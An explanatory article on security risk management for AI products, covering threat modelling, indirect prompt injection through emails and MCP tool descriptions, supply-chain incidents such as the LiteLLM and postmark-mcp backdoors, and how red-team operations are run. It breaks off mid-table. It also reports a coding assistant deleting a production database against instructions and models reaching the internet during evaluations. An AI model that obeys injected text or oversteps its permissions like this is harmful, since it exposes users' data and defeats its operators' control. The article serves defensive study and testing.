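# Security risk management for AI products and its links to AI governance

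## What security teams for AI products do

Security risk management for AI products means finding out how people could attack a product built on an AI model, and how it could fail without an attack, then deciding what to do about each problem. The companies that need it range from frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, to ordinary software firms that rent a model and build it into a help desk or an email client. Executives, customers and regulators ask these companies how they know a product is fit to ship, and the security team has to provide much of the answer. The work is linked to AI governance because laws, standards and audits for AI products draw on this kind of testing.

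Most of these products now run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Security engineers describe the risks using terms that long predate LLMs.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standard definitions for many of those terms. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system, for instance by exposing data, altering it or disrupting a service. Sources of threats include human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as well as attackers. For example, an attack, an administrator's mistake or a power cut could each take down the same server.

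A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software, so a company that lets any employee connect a new data source without review has a vulnerability even if its code is flawless. Risk typically depends on how much harm an event would cause and how likely it is. The 2012 guide doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the two. A flaw that anyone can trigger but that reveals only a public help page may well be a smaller risk than an obscure one that reveals medical records.

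NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". If a named person decides to ship the product despite this risk and records the decision, that record is a risk acceptance.

An email assistant shows how the terms fit together. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text that instructs the assistant to display a malicious link. The threat is the scammer's attack. The vulnerability is that LLMs have difficulty telling the developer's instructions from the contents of an email. The harm depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. A filter that catches most such messages lowers the likelihood,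 and the messages it misses are part of the residual risk.

A security team for an AI product begins by listing the product's parts and the data and tools they can reach. It then writes a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the system, by what route, through what weakness and with what effect. Next it tests the product, partly through AI red teaming, in which testers look for harms by acting as attackers or as ordinary users who run into a failure. The team rates each finding by harm and likelihood, and then either engineers fix it or someone with the authority to accept the risk does so. After release, the team monitors the product, responds to incidents and reports to executives, customers and, where the law requires it, regulators. It returns to an earlier step after each incident or change to the product.

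### The model and the system around it

That cycle also applies to other software, but the thing under test is specific to AI, and the most common confusion about it is where the model ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture needed to use them. An AI system adds at least an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, is therefore part of the system, not the model, however strongly it shapes the answers. For a security team, the system is the whole product under assessment: model, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, interface and infrastructure.

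The distinction between models and systems matters legally because laws such as the EU's AI Act assign separate duties for each. Sun and colleagues found more definitions of AI systems and related terms (83) than of models (43), with some double counting. They also cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had led the model to produce the material.

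Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a video-processing product in which an outdated software component would have let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. This was a familiar kind of flaw, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it. Risk depends as much on how a product is used as on its components. The same LLM may help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, where a mistake can do far more damage.

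A model cannot act by itself. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file is deleted only if the surrounding software runs the command. An agent is a system that runs such commands, using tools such as email, a browser or a command line to pursue a task over several steps. Much of an agent's security therefore depends on what its builders allow it to access.

### One stream of text

Suppose the user of the email assistant asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application takes the developer's system instructions, appends the user's request, fetches the emails and appends those too. It converts the whole into tokens and hands them to the model, which computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In outline:

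> system instructions + user's request + retrieved emails → one stream of text → model → answer or tool call

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses this in notation. If *p* is the prompt that describes the task, *d* is the data and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, the model *F* computes *F(p‖d)*. The model receives the prompt and the data as one input, whereas a security engineer would want two separate inputs. Whoever wrote the emails has therefore written part of the model's input, and if an email contains something phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. It is indirect when the text is in content that the product retrieves, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that a user gives the model to make it produce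 what its safety rules forbid.

Developers label the parts of a model's input as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers one explanation. It used probes to measure, from a model's internal states, which role the model assigns to a piece of text, and found that the role depends more on the text's style than on its label. The model represents web page text written like a user's request in much the same way as a real request. The degree of confusion, measured before the model generated any tokens, also predicted whether an attack would succeed. This evidence about the mechanism suggests that the failure goes deeper than badly chosen labels.

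Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Applications query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms and the database executed them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that LLMs allow no such fix, because a model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling it to approve the application. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the weakness, and advises companies that cannot tolerate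 the remaining risk to consider not using an LLM for the job.

Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become much rarer, as buffer overflows have thanks to layered defences and better design. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which oversized input spills into neighbouring memory. David C would probably resist the comparison, since he lists buffer overflows with SQL injection among the flaws where data and instructions really do differ and a defender can enforce the difference. The two views are closer than they look, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim only that defences can make attacks harder, and they too tell designers to assume that an LLM given untrusted input may produce any output. On either view, a team should plan for some injections to succeed.

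Even a perfect boundary would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes attacks in which false data in a tool call leads the agent to do what the attacker wants, even though it follows no outside instruction. For example, an agent asked to pay invoices might pay a forged one with the wrong account number. The forged invoice contains no command, so the agent has followed only its user's instructions.

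### Variable outputs, changing models and language as code

Unlike most ordinary software, an LLM product often responds differently when given the same input twice, because it usually draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. Testers can usually reproduce a conventional vulnerability, but they can't tell from a single harmful answer how often the same prompt, or a similar one, would produce another. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

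When a tester reports that an attack on an LLM product didn't work, the report is weak evidence that the product is secure unless it includes the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who tries it a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

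The product's behaviour can also change while its own code stays the same, when the company that supplies the model replaces it with a newer version. Microsoft asserts in *Microsoft SDL* (February 2026) that model updates, new tools and shifting agent behaviour now outpace traditional security review. It gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and a better model is not always safer. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, a useful trait that may also make them easier to jailbreak. Larger models can also often decode text in unusual encodings that smaller ones cannot process, so an upgrade may enable an attack that an earlier test had correctly ruled out. NIST warned in 2012 that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time", and when a product runs on another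 company's model, that company partly determines how long an assessment stays valid.

Natural-language input is also hard to validate. A programmer can make a date field reject everything except dates, but an email assistant has to accept any email, and any sentence in it may act as a command. The text in effect serves as code, but it lacks the fixed grammar that lets a conventional program reject malformed input. Blocking known phrases helps little, as David C notes, because an attacker can rephrase a request without limit.

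### Security and safety

Safety concerns accidental failures and security concerns deliberate attacks, though people who work on AI often use the terms interchangeably. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with an example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the checksum again, and if the two numbers differ, noise has corrupted the message. But if Eve deliberately alters the message, she can recalculate the checksum too, and Bob won't notice the change. To detect it, Alice needs to add a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The checksum is a safety measure, and the keyed code is a security measure.

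Lin and colleagues therefore divide the field by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy of failures in AI agents divides it by result. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability; a safety failure harms users or society, for example when an agent serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. The two schemes classify jailbreaks differently. Deliberately extracting dangerous content from a model is a security matter under Lin and colleagues' scheme because it is an attack, but a safety matter under Microsoft's because the harm lies in the content.

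Dividing security from safety by result is more practical for a product team, because a harmful answer looks the same whoever asked for it. Under this division, security is about attackers who harm the system or its users, and safety is about harm that the system produces, with or without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues test for both, and their safety work includes conversations in which a tester plays a distressed user with no hostile intent. They judge that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when someone extracts it on purpose.

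Combining security and safety tests makes engineering sense because each kind of problem can lead to the other. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and an attacker can exploit a safety flaw such as a predictable bias. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model hard against attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary requests, and that a patch for one harmful behaviour may open a new way around the defences. A team that tested only for attacks could therefore approve a fix that made the product worse for ordinary users.

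### From software security to agents

The practice grew out of conventional software security, and Microsoft is a well-documented example. In 2004 the company mandated its secure development lifecycle (SDL), a set of security activities for each stage of building and running software. It set up its AI red team in 2018, when the main concerns were traditional vulnerabilities and evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2020 Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It has since become MITRE ATLAS, which testers use to classify the techniques they try.

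The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In February 2023 Microsoft released an AI-powered Bing Chat, the first of its copilots. These assistants connect an LLM to other software, databases and outside sources, and each connection gave attackers another place to put text that the LLM would read. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and a growing share of that work tested for safety harms as well as security flaws.

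Agents changed security teams' work again. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy singled out memory, which lets an agent carry information from one task to the next. Without checks on what enters its memory, an agent can store instructions from an attacker's email, then retrieve and follow them, possibly causing harm long after the email arrived. By February 2026, Microsoft was extending its SDL to cover agents' memory, identities and permissions, as well as ways to shut down AI systems.

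## Listing components and modelling threats

A security team begins with an inventory of the AI systems that the company builds, buys and uses, because it can't judge the permissions of an agent it doesn't know exists. For each system, it records the model and version, the data sources, the tools and their permissions, and the person responsible for the system. The team needs to record permissions exactly, because a feature that only has to read a calendar may hold a credential that also lets it delete email, and an attacker who takes over the feature can do whatever the credential allows. Naming an owner ensures that someone is responsible for deciding what to do when a tester finds a flaw.

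The hardest systems to list are the ones that nobody submitted for review. An employee connects a free note-taking service to customer calls, a programmer installs a coding agent, or a supplier switches on an AI feature in a product that the company approved years ago. Security people call such unreviewed use shadow AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, covered it in a 2026 report on agents. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, that report cites IBM data in which only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI. The share that would detect it is probably lower, since some organisations may not carry out their policies. Places to look include expense claims, network logs and the list of outside applications that employees have given access to their work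 accounts.

Inventories also go out of date quickly. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked, seven released updates daily or more often, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A spreadsheet updated each quarter can't keep up with that, so software has to generate at least the list of versions.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies publish the minimum elements each list should include. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which products contain it. In 2023 CISA argued that these lists should also include models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

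In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum elements that a software bill of materials for AI should contain in addition to the ordinary ones. It grouped these into seven clusters: the document itself, the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

Besides a name and version, the model entries list the model's intended use, its known weaknesses and its lineage, meaning the earlier models it was derived from. If researchers find a hidden behaviour in a widely used base model, a company with lineage records can look up which of its products use models derived from it. The entries also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.

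The data-flow entry in the system cluster is probably the most useful for threat modelling. It describes what passes between the components and which outside services the system calls, including any web searches it makes. A security engineer can use it to find where untrusted text enters the system and where the company's data could leave. A related entry on data usage points to documentation of what the supplier logs and whether it uses customers' inputs to improve its model.

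The guidance is voluntary and allows for missing information. If a producer gives no version for its model, the person who writes the bill of materials should mark the version as "unknown", which shows a buyer what to ask the supplier. A digital signature on the document proves who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but the entries may still be wrong.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* advises companies to generate a bill of materials for every agent they deploy that covers plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as code.

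### Why tool descriptions count as code

Tool descriptions belong in a security inventory because they influence what an agent does. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, an MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool needs. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the model's input text, and the model uses them to choose which tool to call and what to send it.

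A tool's description can therefore carry a prompt injection, just as an email can. Suppose a company installs a currency converter from a public registry, and the converter's publisher later adds an instruction to the description for the model to pass along other data from the conversation. The converter's code hasn't changed, so a malware scanner finds nothing, even though the agent now behaves differently. Microsoft classes this as a new kind of supply-chain attack because the attacker delivers natural-language instructions rather than malicious code.

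The agent also reads the descriptions of all connected tools in one stream. A malicious server can use its description to override how the agent treats a trusted server, so a team that reviews each tool separately may approve tools that are dangerous in combination.

Microsoft recommends that companies verify who published a server before they install it, scan registries for hidden instructions, pin versions and watch for changes. Pinning means fixing the exact version that the product uses, so that an update takes effect only when someone approves it. This gives weak protection when the publisher hosts the server remotely, because the publisher can change the server's description without changing the version number. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the description it approved and compare it with what the server sends. Scanning for hidden instructions, like blocking known phrases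 in a prompt, can miss instructions that are worded differently.

Microsoft counts 99 CVEs (numbered public records of known flaws) for MCP-related software in 2025. Help Net Security describes one in core MCP infrastructure, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, that let attackers run code remotely. The total includes only flaws that people found and published, so it depends on how hard they looked, and it doesn't count attacks. OpenClaw's plugin marketplace provides better evidence of hostile intent. Microsoft reports 336 malicious plugins there for the open-source agent framework, which launched in January 2026, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials.

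### Supply-chain attacks on real products

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single interface to many LLM suppliers, and several popular agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions containing malware that harvested passwords, keys and other credentials. Datadog Security Labs stresses that this was the genuine package, not another with a similar name. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. A bill of materials that listed only what ships in the product would have left the scanner out, so the inventory has to cover build tools too.

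Reports of the attack differ on how long the malicious versions stayed online and how often they were downloaded. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the index that distributes Python packages, puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and the downloads at more than 119,000. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* similarly puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. The usual account, which appears in Help Net Security, wrongly pairs about three hours online with about 47,000 downloads, a figure that matches FutureSearch's count for the 46-minute window.

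The two counts imply similar rates, about 1,020 downloads a minute for FutureSearch and 780 for PyPI, so most of the gap comes from the different lengths of time they cover. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because its staff ran the quarantine. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one automated build system can download a package many times, and FutureSearch found that one of the two versions ran its malware only if a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM.

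Sources also disagree about who was behind the attack. Datadog attributes it to a campaign called TeamPCP, while the OWASP report, according to Help Net Security, names an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. They agree that the attack came through Trivy, which matters more to a defender than who was responsible.

Exposure depended on pinning, the practice of fixing which version of a component is installed. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted a malicious version. Companies with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every component, were safe unless they regenerated it during the attack. According to a LiteLLM statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, customers who ran the official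 packaged version of its proxy server were unaffected because that version pinned its components.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published within a recent period, such as the past three days. Three days would have been enough here, since the first report of malware came 79 minutes after upload. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a vulnerability scanner that lets those fixes through.

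The postmark-mcp case shows why checking a component once isn't enough. The package was an MCP server for sending email, copied from a genuine library. Its developer published fifteen clean versions, then in version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address he controlled. Any of the earlier versions would have passed a review at installation. The agent followed its instructions correctly, and the emails still reached their intended recipients, so users had little reason to notice.

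Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, reported 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads and says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025. Both numbers may be roughly right, because OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed the package as malicious only eleven days later.

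Knowing how a product connects to its suppliers also helps a company tell customers quickly whether an attack on a supplier affects them. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the official Python package of the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* could rule out any effect on LiteLLM users, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never installs that package.

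### What a product firm can check about a model

Most product firms buy the model, the component that matters most, and can inspect very little of it. A firm that downloads a model's weights (its trained parameters) can compute their hash and compare it with the publisher's. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but the firm can't learn from the hash what went into the training. The firm can keep running the downloaded version for as long as it likes.

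A firm that rents a model over an API, an interface for sending requests to the supplier's servers, can check less than a firm that downloads one. It sees a version name and the model's answers, but it can't compute a hash of the weights because it never receives them. It also has to rely on the supplier's account of what the training data contained and what happens to the text it sends. Testing can't rule out a behaviour that someone planted in training and that only a rare input triggers, whether the model is rented or downloaded.

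A firm with only API access can still test for many of the attacks it is likely to face. Some attacks use the model's internal calculations to construct a harmful input, which usually requires full access. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work just as well, and they expect real attackers to prefer them. The firm is far less likely to detect a planted behaviour, so for that risk it relies on the supplier's documents and contract.

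Each security duty falls to the party that controls the relevant part of the system. Only the supplier can change the training, secure the servers that host the model or give notice that a version will be withdrawn. The integrator, the firm that builds the model into a product, has sole control over the system prompt, data sources, tools and permissions, and is the only party that can test them together. Even if the supplier has tested the model thoroughly, it may never have connected it to a customer's mailbox. The 2026 edition of OWASP's risk list for LLM applications, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises developers to build the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. That advice leaves the integrator with most of the work of dealing with prompt injection.

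Neither the supplier nor the integrator can fully assess a version change alone, because the supplier knows what changed in the model and the integrator knows which of its product's behaviours depended on the old version. A sensible contract gives the integrator notice of version changes and time to retest, names a contact for reporting flaws and states how long the supplier keeps the data. An integrator that can't get these terms should record the gap as a residual risk.

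### Microsoft's threat ontology

With an inventory in hand, the team can ask what might go wrong. Microsoft's AI red team organises its answers under a set of headings that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a threat model ontology:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person whose behaviour the testers imitate.
- Tactics and techniques: the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and the methods for completing each stage, such as a jailbreak. Testers also record the procedure, the exact steps that reproduce the attack.
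- Weakness: whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- Impact: the harm that follows, such as stolen data or dangerous content.

A threat model that covers only attackers would miss damage done by actors with no hostile intent. In 2025, according to Help Net Security, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same permissions to do the same damage.

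One attack can combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and cause several impacts. In one operation, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data, which revealed the names of the product's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A form with a single line for "the vulnerability" would leave out most of these details.

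Although impact comes last in the ontology, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there and work backwards to how someone could cause it. A team that starts from techniques tends to collect odd outputs, many of which would harm nobody. They base this advice on their own experience, not on a comparison with teams that started from techniques, but the reasoning is sound. However, a team can only start from harms it has thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that foreseeing harms is difficult, and suggest asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

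### An assistant that reads and sends email

A software firm might sell an email assistant that summarises a user's mail and, when asked, writes and sends replies. The product manager is the owner. The inventory lists a rented model, a system prompt, read access to the whole mailbox and the address book, and a third-party MCP server that can send messages to any address in the user's name. The assistant therefore combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

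The team starts with the possible impacts. Private mail could leave the company. A message the user never meant to send could go out. The user could act on a false summary, for instance by paying a forged invoice. Someone could flood the mailbox with long messages and run up the firm's bill for the model.

The team starts from the loss of private mail and works backwards to list the ways data could get out. The send tool is the obvious route. The MCP server is another, since it handles every outgoing message, as postmark-mcp did. The summary is a less obvious route. If it contains the address of an image, the user's mail program may fetch the image automatically, and the request can carry data to whoever runs the server at that address. A team that began by asking how someone might inject a prompt could easily have considered only the send tool.

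For each route the team then asks who could use it and what would have to be true for them to succeed. Four of the resulting entries look like this:

| Actor | Tactics and techniques | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who knows the user's address | Hides an instruction in an email, which the assistant reads while summarising | The model may follow instructions in data; the send tool accepts any recipient | Private mail leaves the company |
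| A fraudster | Sends a forged invoice containing no instruction | The assistant repeats a sender's claims as fact | The user pays the wrong account |
| The publisher of the MCP server | Releases clean versions, then one that copies messages | The firm installs updates without reviewing them | An outsider receives every sent message |
| The user, with no hostile intent | Asks for a reply to "Anna" when the address book holds two | The assistant guesses and sends without asking | Confidential text reaches the wrong person |

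The stranger's attack needs three things to happen. The assistant must read the message (*A*), the model must follow the instruction (*B*), and the send tool must deliver the result (*C*). The probability of harm from one message is

> P(harm) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The assistant reads all incoming mail, so P(A) is close to 1. Suppose the model follows 2% of such instructions and the tool sends whatever it receives. The probability of harm is then 2% per message. A filter that halves the model's failures brings it to 1%, and nobody can be sure that the filter will do as well against the next attacker. If ordinary code instead stops the tool from sending to any address outside the company until the user confirms it, P(C) falls sharply, however badly the model behaves. It doesn't fall to zero, because a user may confirm without reading.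 The rule also does nothing about images in the summary or a dishonest MCP server, which need controls of their own.

Neither the filter nor the confirmation rule would stop the forged invoice. The case of the two Annas involves no attack, but the confirmation step would help there too if it showed the full address.

### What the catalogues are for

Working backwards from impact can miss harms that the team never imagined. Published catalogues of attacks and failures can help the team find them. The catalogues serve different purposes, so ranking them makes little sense.

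MITRE ATLAS names and describes methods of attacking AI systems, and Microsoft's testers use it alongside MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue of conventional attacks. In one test, a model that reads images usually refused harmful requests given as text but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture. They recorded the attack under the ATLAS techniques for access through an API and for prompt injection. Shared labels let a company compare its findings with another's or check whether it has tested a given technique, but they don't rank the techniques by how much they matter for its product.

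OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to help developers and security staff set priorities. The 2026 edition appeared on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In order, its entries are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs), supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the databases that retrieve text for a model, and improper output handling. The image that carries data out of a summary is an example of improper output handling.

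OWASP (2026) presents the use of incident data as this edition's main advance. According to Invicti, a security vendor, a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, and incidents collected from public vulnerability databases determine the other quarter. Of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incident count.

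OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to teams' efforts to stop it, which mean that few clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti concludes that the defences are working. The data can't support that conclusion, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products and versions. Prompt injection exploits the way LLMs read text in general, so many cases may go unrecorded whether or not a defence held. The ranking is mainly informed professional opinion, modestly corrected by the data. It is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a type of risk, but it is a poor substitute for the company's own priorities.

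OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 to cover systems that take actions. Invicti distinguishes the two lists by whether the model is a component inside an application or an actor with tools and memory. An assistant that only summarised email would fall mostly under the LLM list, but the team needs both lists once it can send messages. The lists overlap heavily, since OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten agentic categories.

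Teams can use Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents, updated to version 2.0 in June 2026, as a list of questions for threat modelling. For each category, the team asks whether the failure can happen in its system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. Microsoft added seven categories in the update, based partly on a year of red teaming. Applying these seven categories to the email assistant gives the following results.

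- Agentic supply chain compromise: the MCP server's publisher could change a tool description as well as the code, which the table above leaves out.
- MCP and plugin abuse: if the firm later adds a calendar server, that server's description could alter how the assistant uses the mail tool.
- Goal hijacking: an email could redirect the assistant with an instruction that looks like part of its task, such as a request to put one supplier's offers first in every summary.
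- Session context contamination: an early message could plant a false detail, such as a new address for the finance department, that shapes a reply many steps later without any single step looking suspicious.
- Capability and architecture disclosure: someone could get the assistant to reveal its tools and the rules for when it asks for confirmation, then design an attack around them.
- Inter-agent trust escalation, in which one agent falsely claims authority over another: this can't happen while the assistant works alone.
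- Visual attacks on computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen: these don't apply either, because the assistant reads mail through a programming interface.

The team should record why the last two don't apply, because they may apply to a later version of the product. For this assistant, context contamination and disclosure are the most valuable additions. The team had started from impacts, and these two make other attacks easier without being impacts in themselves.

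Catalogues lag behind products. Microsoft's first version had no category for agents that work through a screen, although such agents were in production a year later. Categories also describe failures one at a time, while attackers combine them, as Microsoft's testers did when they went from function names to a script and then to stolen data. No catalogue can include the facts of a particular business. "Excessive agency" would cover the reply to the wrong Anna in general terms, but only someone familiar with the customer would know that one Anna is the company's lawyer and the other works for its competitor.

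## Red teaming a deployed product

A threat model lists the ways a product might fail. A red team attacks the working product to find out which of these are real and to look for others the list left out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Security people still call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team.

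### One operation from start to finish

Suppose the firm that sells the email assistant asks a red team to test it. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on rules of engagement, a written statement of what the testers may attack, which attackers they will imitate, what they must not do and what legal protection they have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) borrows these rules from conventional security testing and lists each side's duties. The host, the company that owns the product, states the results it wants, protects testers who act in good faith and lets them publish flaws after a grace period. The testers keep to the agreed limits and threat model, even if some other attack would be more interesting.

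The firm can authorise attacks on its own prompts, code and servers, but the MCP server that sends the mail belongs to another company, so the testers build an imitation of it and make the imitation misbehave. They use test mailboxes filled with invented mail so that a successful attack exposes no real secrets. The rules also cover how to isolate the test and when to stop it. Containment is a real concern because OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside testers.

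For high-risk products, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing down whether the imagined attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools are available, how far testers may go in deceiving people, and what counts as success. The definition of success matters because testers who only have to make the assistant behave strangely will report a long list of strange behaviour. Requiring them to get a marked phrase out of a test mailbox and into an account they control outside the company leaves no room for dispute about whether the attack worked.

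The firm also has to decide how much access to give the testers. Testers with an ordinary customer's account see what an outside attacker sees, and they spend much of their time working out how the product fits together. They find more in a week if they also have the system prompt, the tool definitions and the logs, though most attackers would be unable to find some of it. A firm that can afford only a short test should probably give inside access, since real attackers have no deadline. The report can then state how much access each finding required.

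Next the testers choose target impacts, working backwards from the harm as in the threat model. Here they choose the loss of private mail. Sinha and colleagues advise putting a value on the system's assets before the engagement, which helps settle disagreements about which impacts to spend time on. The testers can also drop attacks that require capabilities the model lacks, such as instructions in an encoding it can't read.

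The testers then start probing the product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for testing what an agent does as well as what it writes, because an agent can give a harmless answer while a tool call sends the user's data elsewhere. Its method includes comparing what the agent can do with what its documentation declares, testing the limits on its authority, data and time, and sending its tools malformed or extreme values. Testers also plant content in one session and check whether it has an effect later or in another agent. With the email assistant, the comparison might show that it can read an archive folder missing from the inventory.

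Individual findings often look minor. For example, testers might find that an email assistant names its tools when asked, that a stranger's email can change the wording of its summaries, and that the user's mail program loads images that appear in those summaries. An engineer might reasonably give each finding a low priority, but together they may let a stranger steal private company mail. The testers have to run the whole sequence to show that it works.

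The testers must record the exact steps, the product and model versions, the settings, and the number of successful attempts out of the total, so that someone else can repeat the test. Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT can run the repeated attempts. The testers should take proof from the logs and the outside account that received the marked phrase, not from the assistant's description of what it did, because a model's output can describe sending a message that was never sent.

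In the report, the testers then explain the impact of each weakness, who could exploit it and what they tried without success. Sinha and colleagues expect the red team to demonstrate the flaw and make a fair case for its risk, and they expect the host to work with the team on a remedy. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the mitigations. Since no known patch eliminates prompt injection, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording it as a class of weakness and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. A product team can then close the entry for its own vulnerability without claiming to have solved prompt injection in general.

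The operation ends with a retest. The testers need to vary the original attack and try other routes to the same impact, because a filter that blocks only the attack's exact wording would pass a simple repeat. They also need to check ordinary use, since a fix can create a new fault, such as making the assistant refuse every email containing a link. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several such rounds of testing and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models. They suggest that having attackers and defenders work together continuously, known as purple teaming, may make a system harder to attack than a single round does.

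### What other kinds of test can find

A company may already pay for a penetration test, in which testers try to break into its systems through technical flaws, or may cite its model supplier's benchmark scores. Governments and specialist firms also test some products. These practices overlap, and companies use the terms for them loosely, but each tends to reveal different problems.

| Test | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
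|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Outdated components, exposed servers, faulty access controls | Attacks written in ordinary language; harmful answers to ordinary users |
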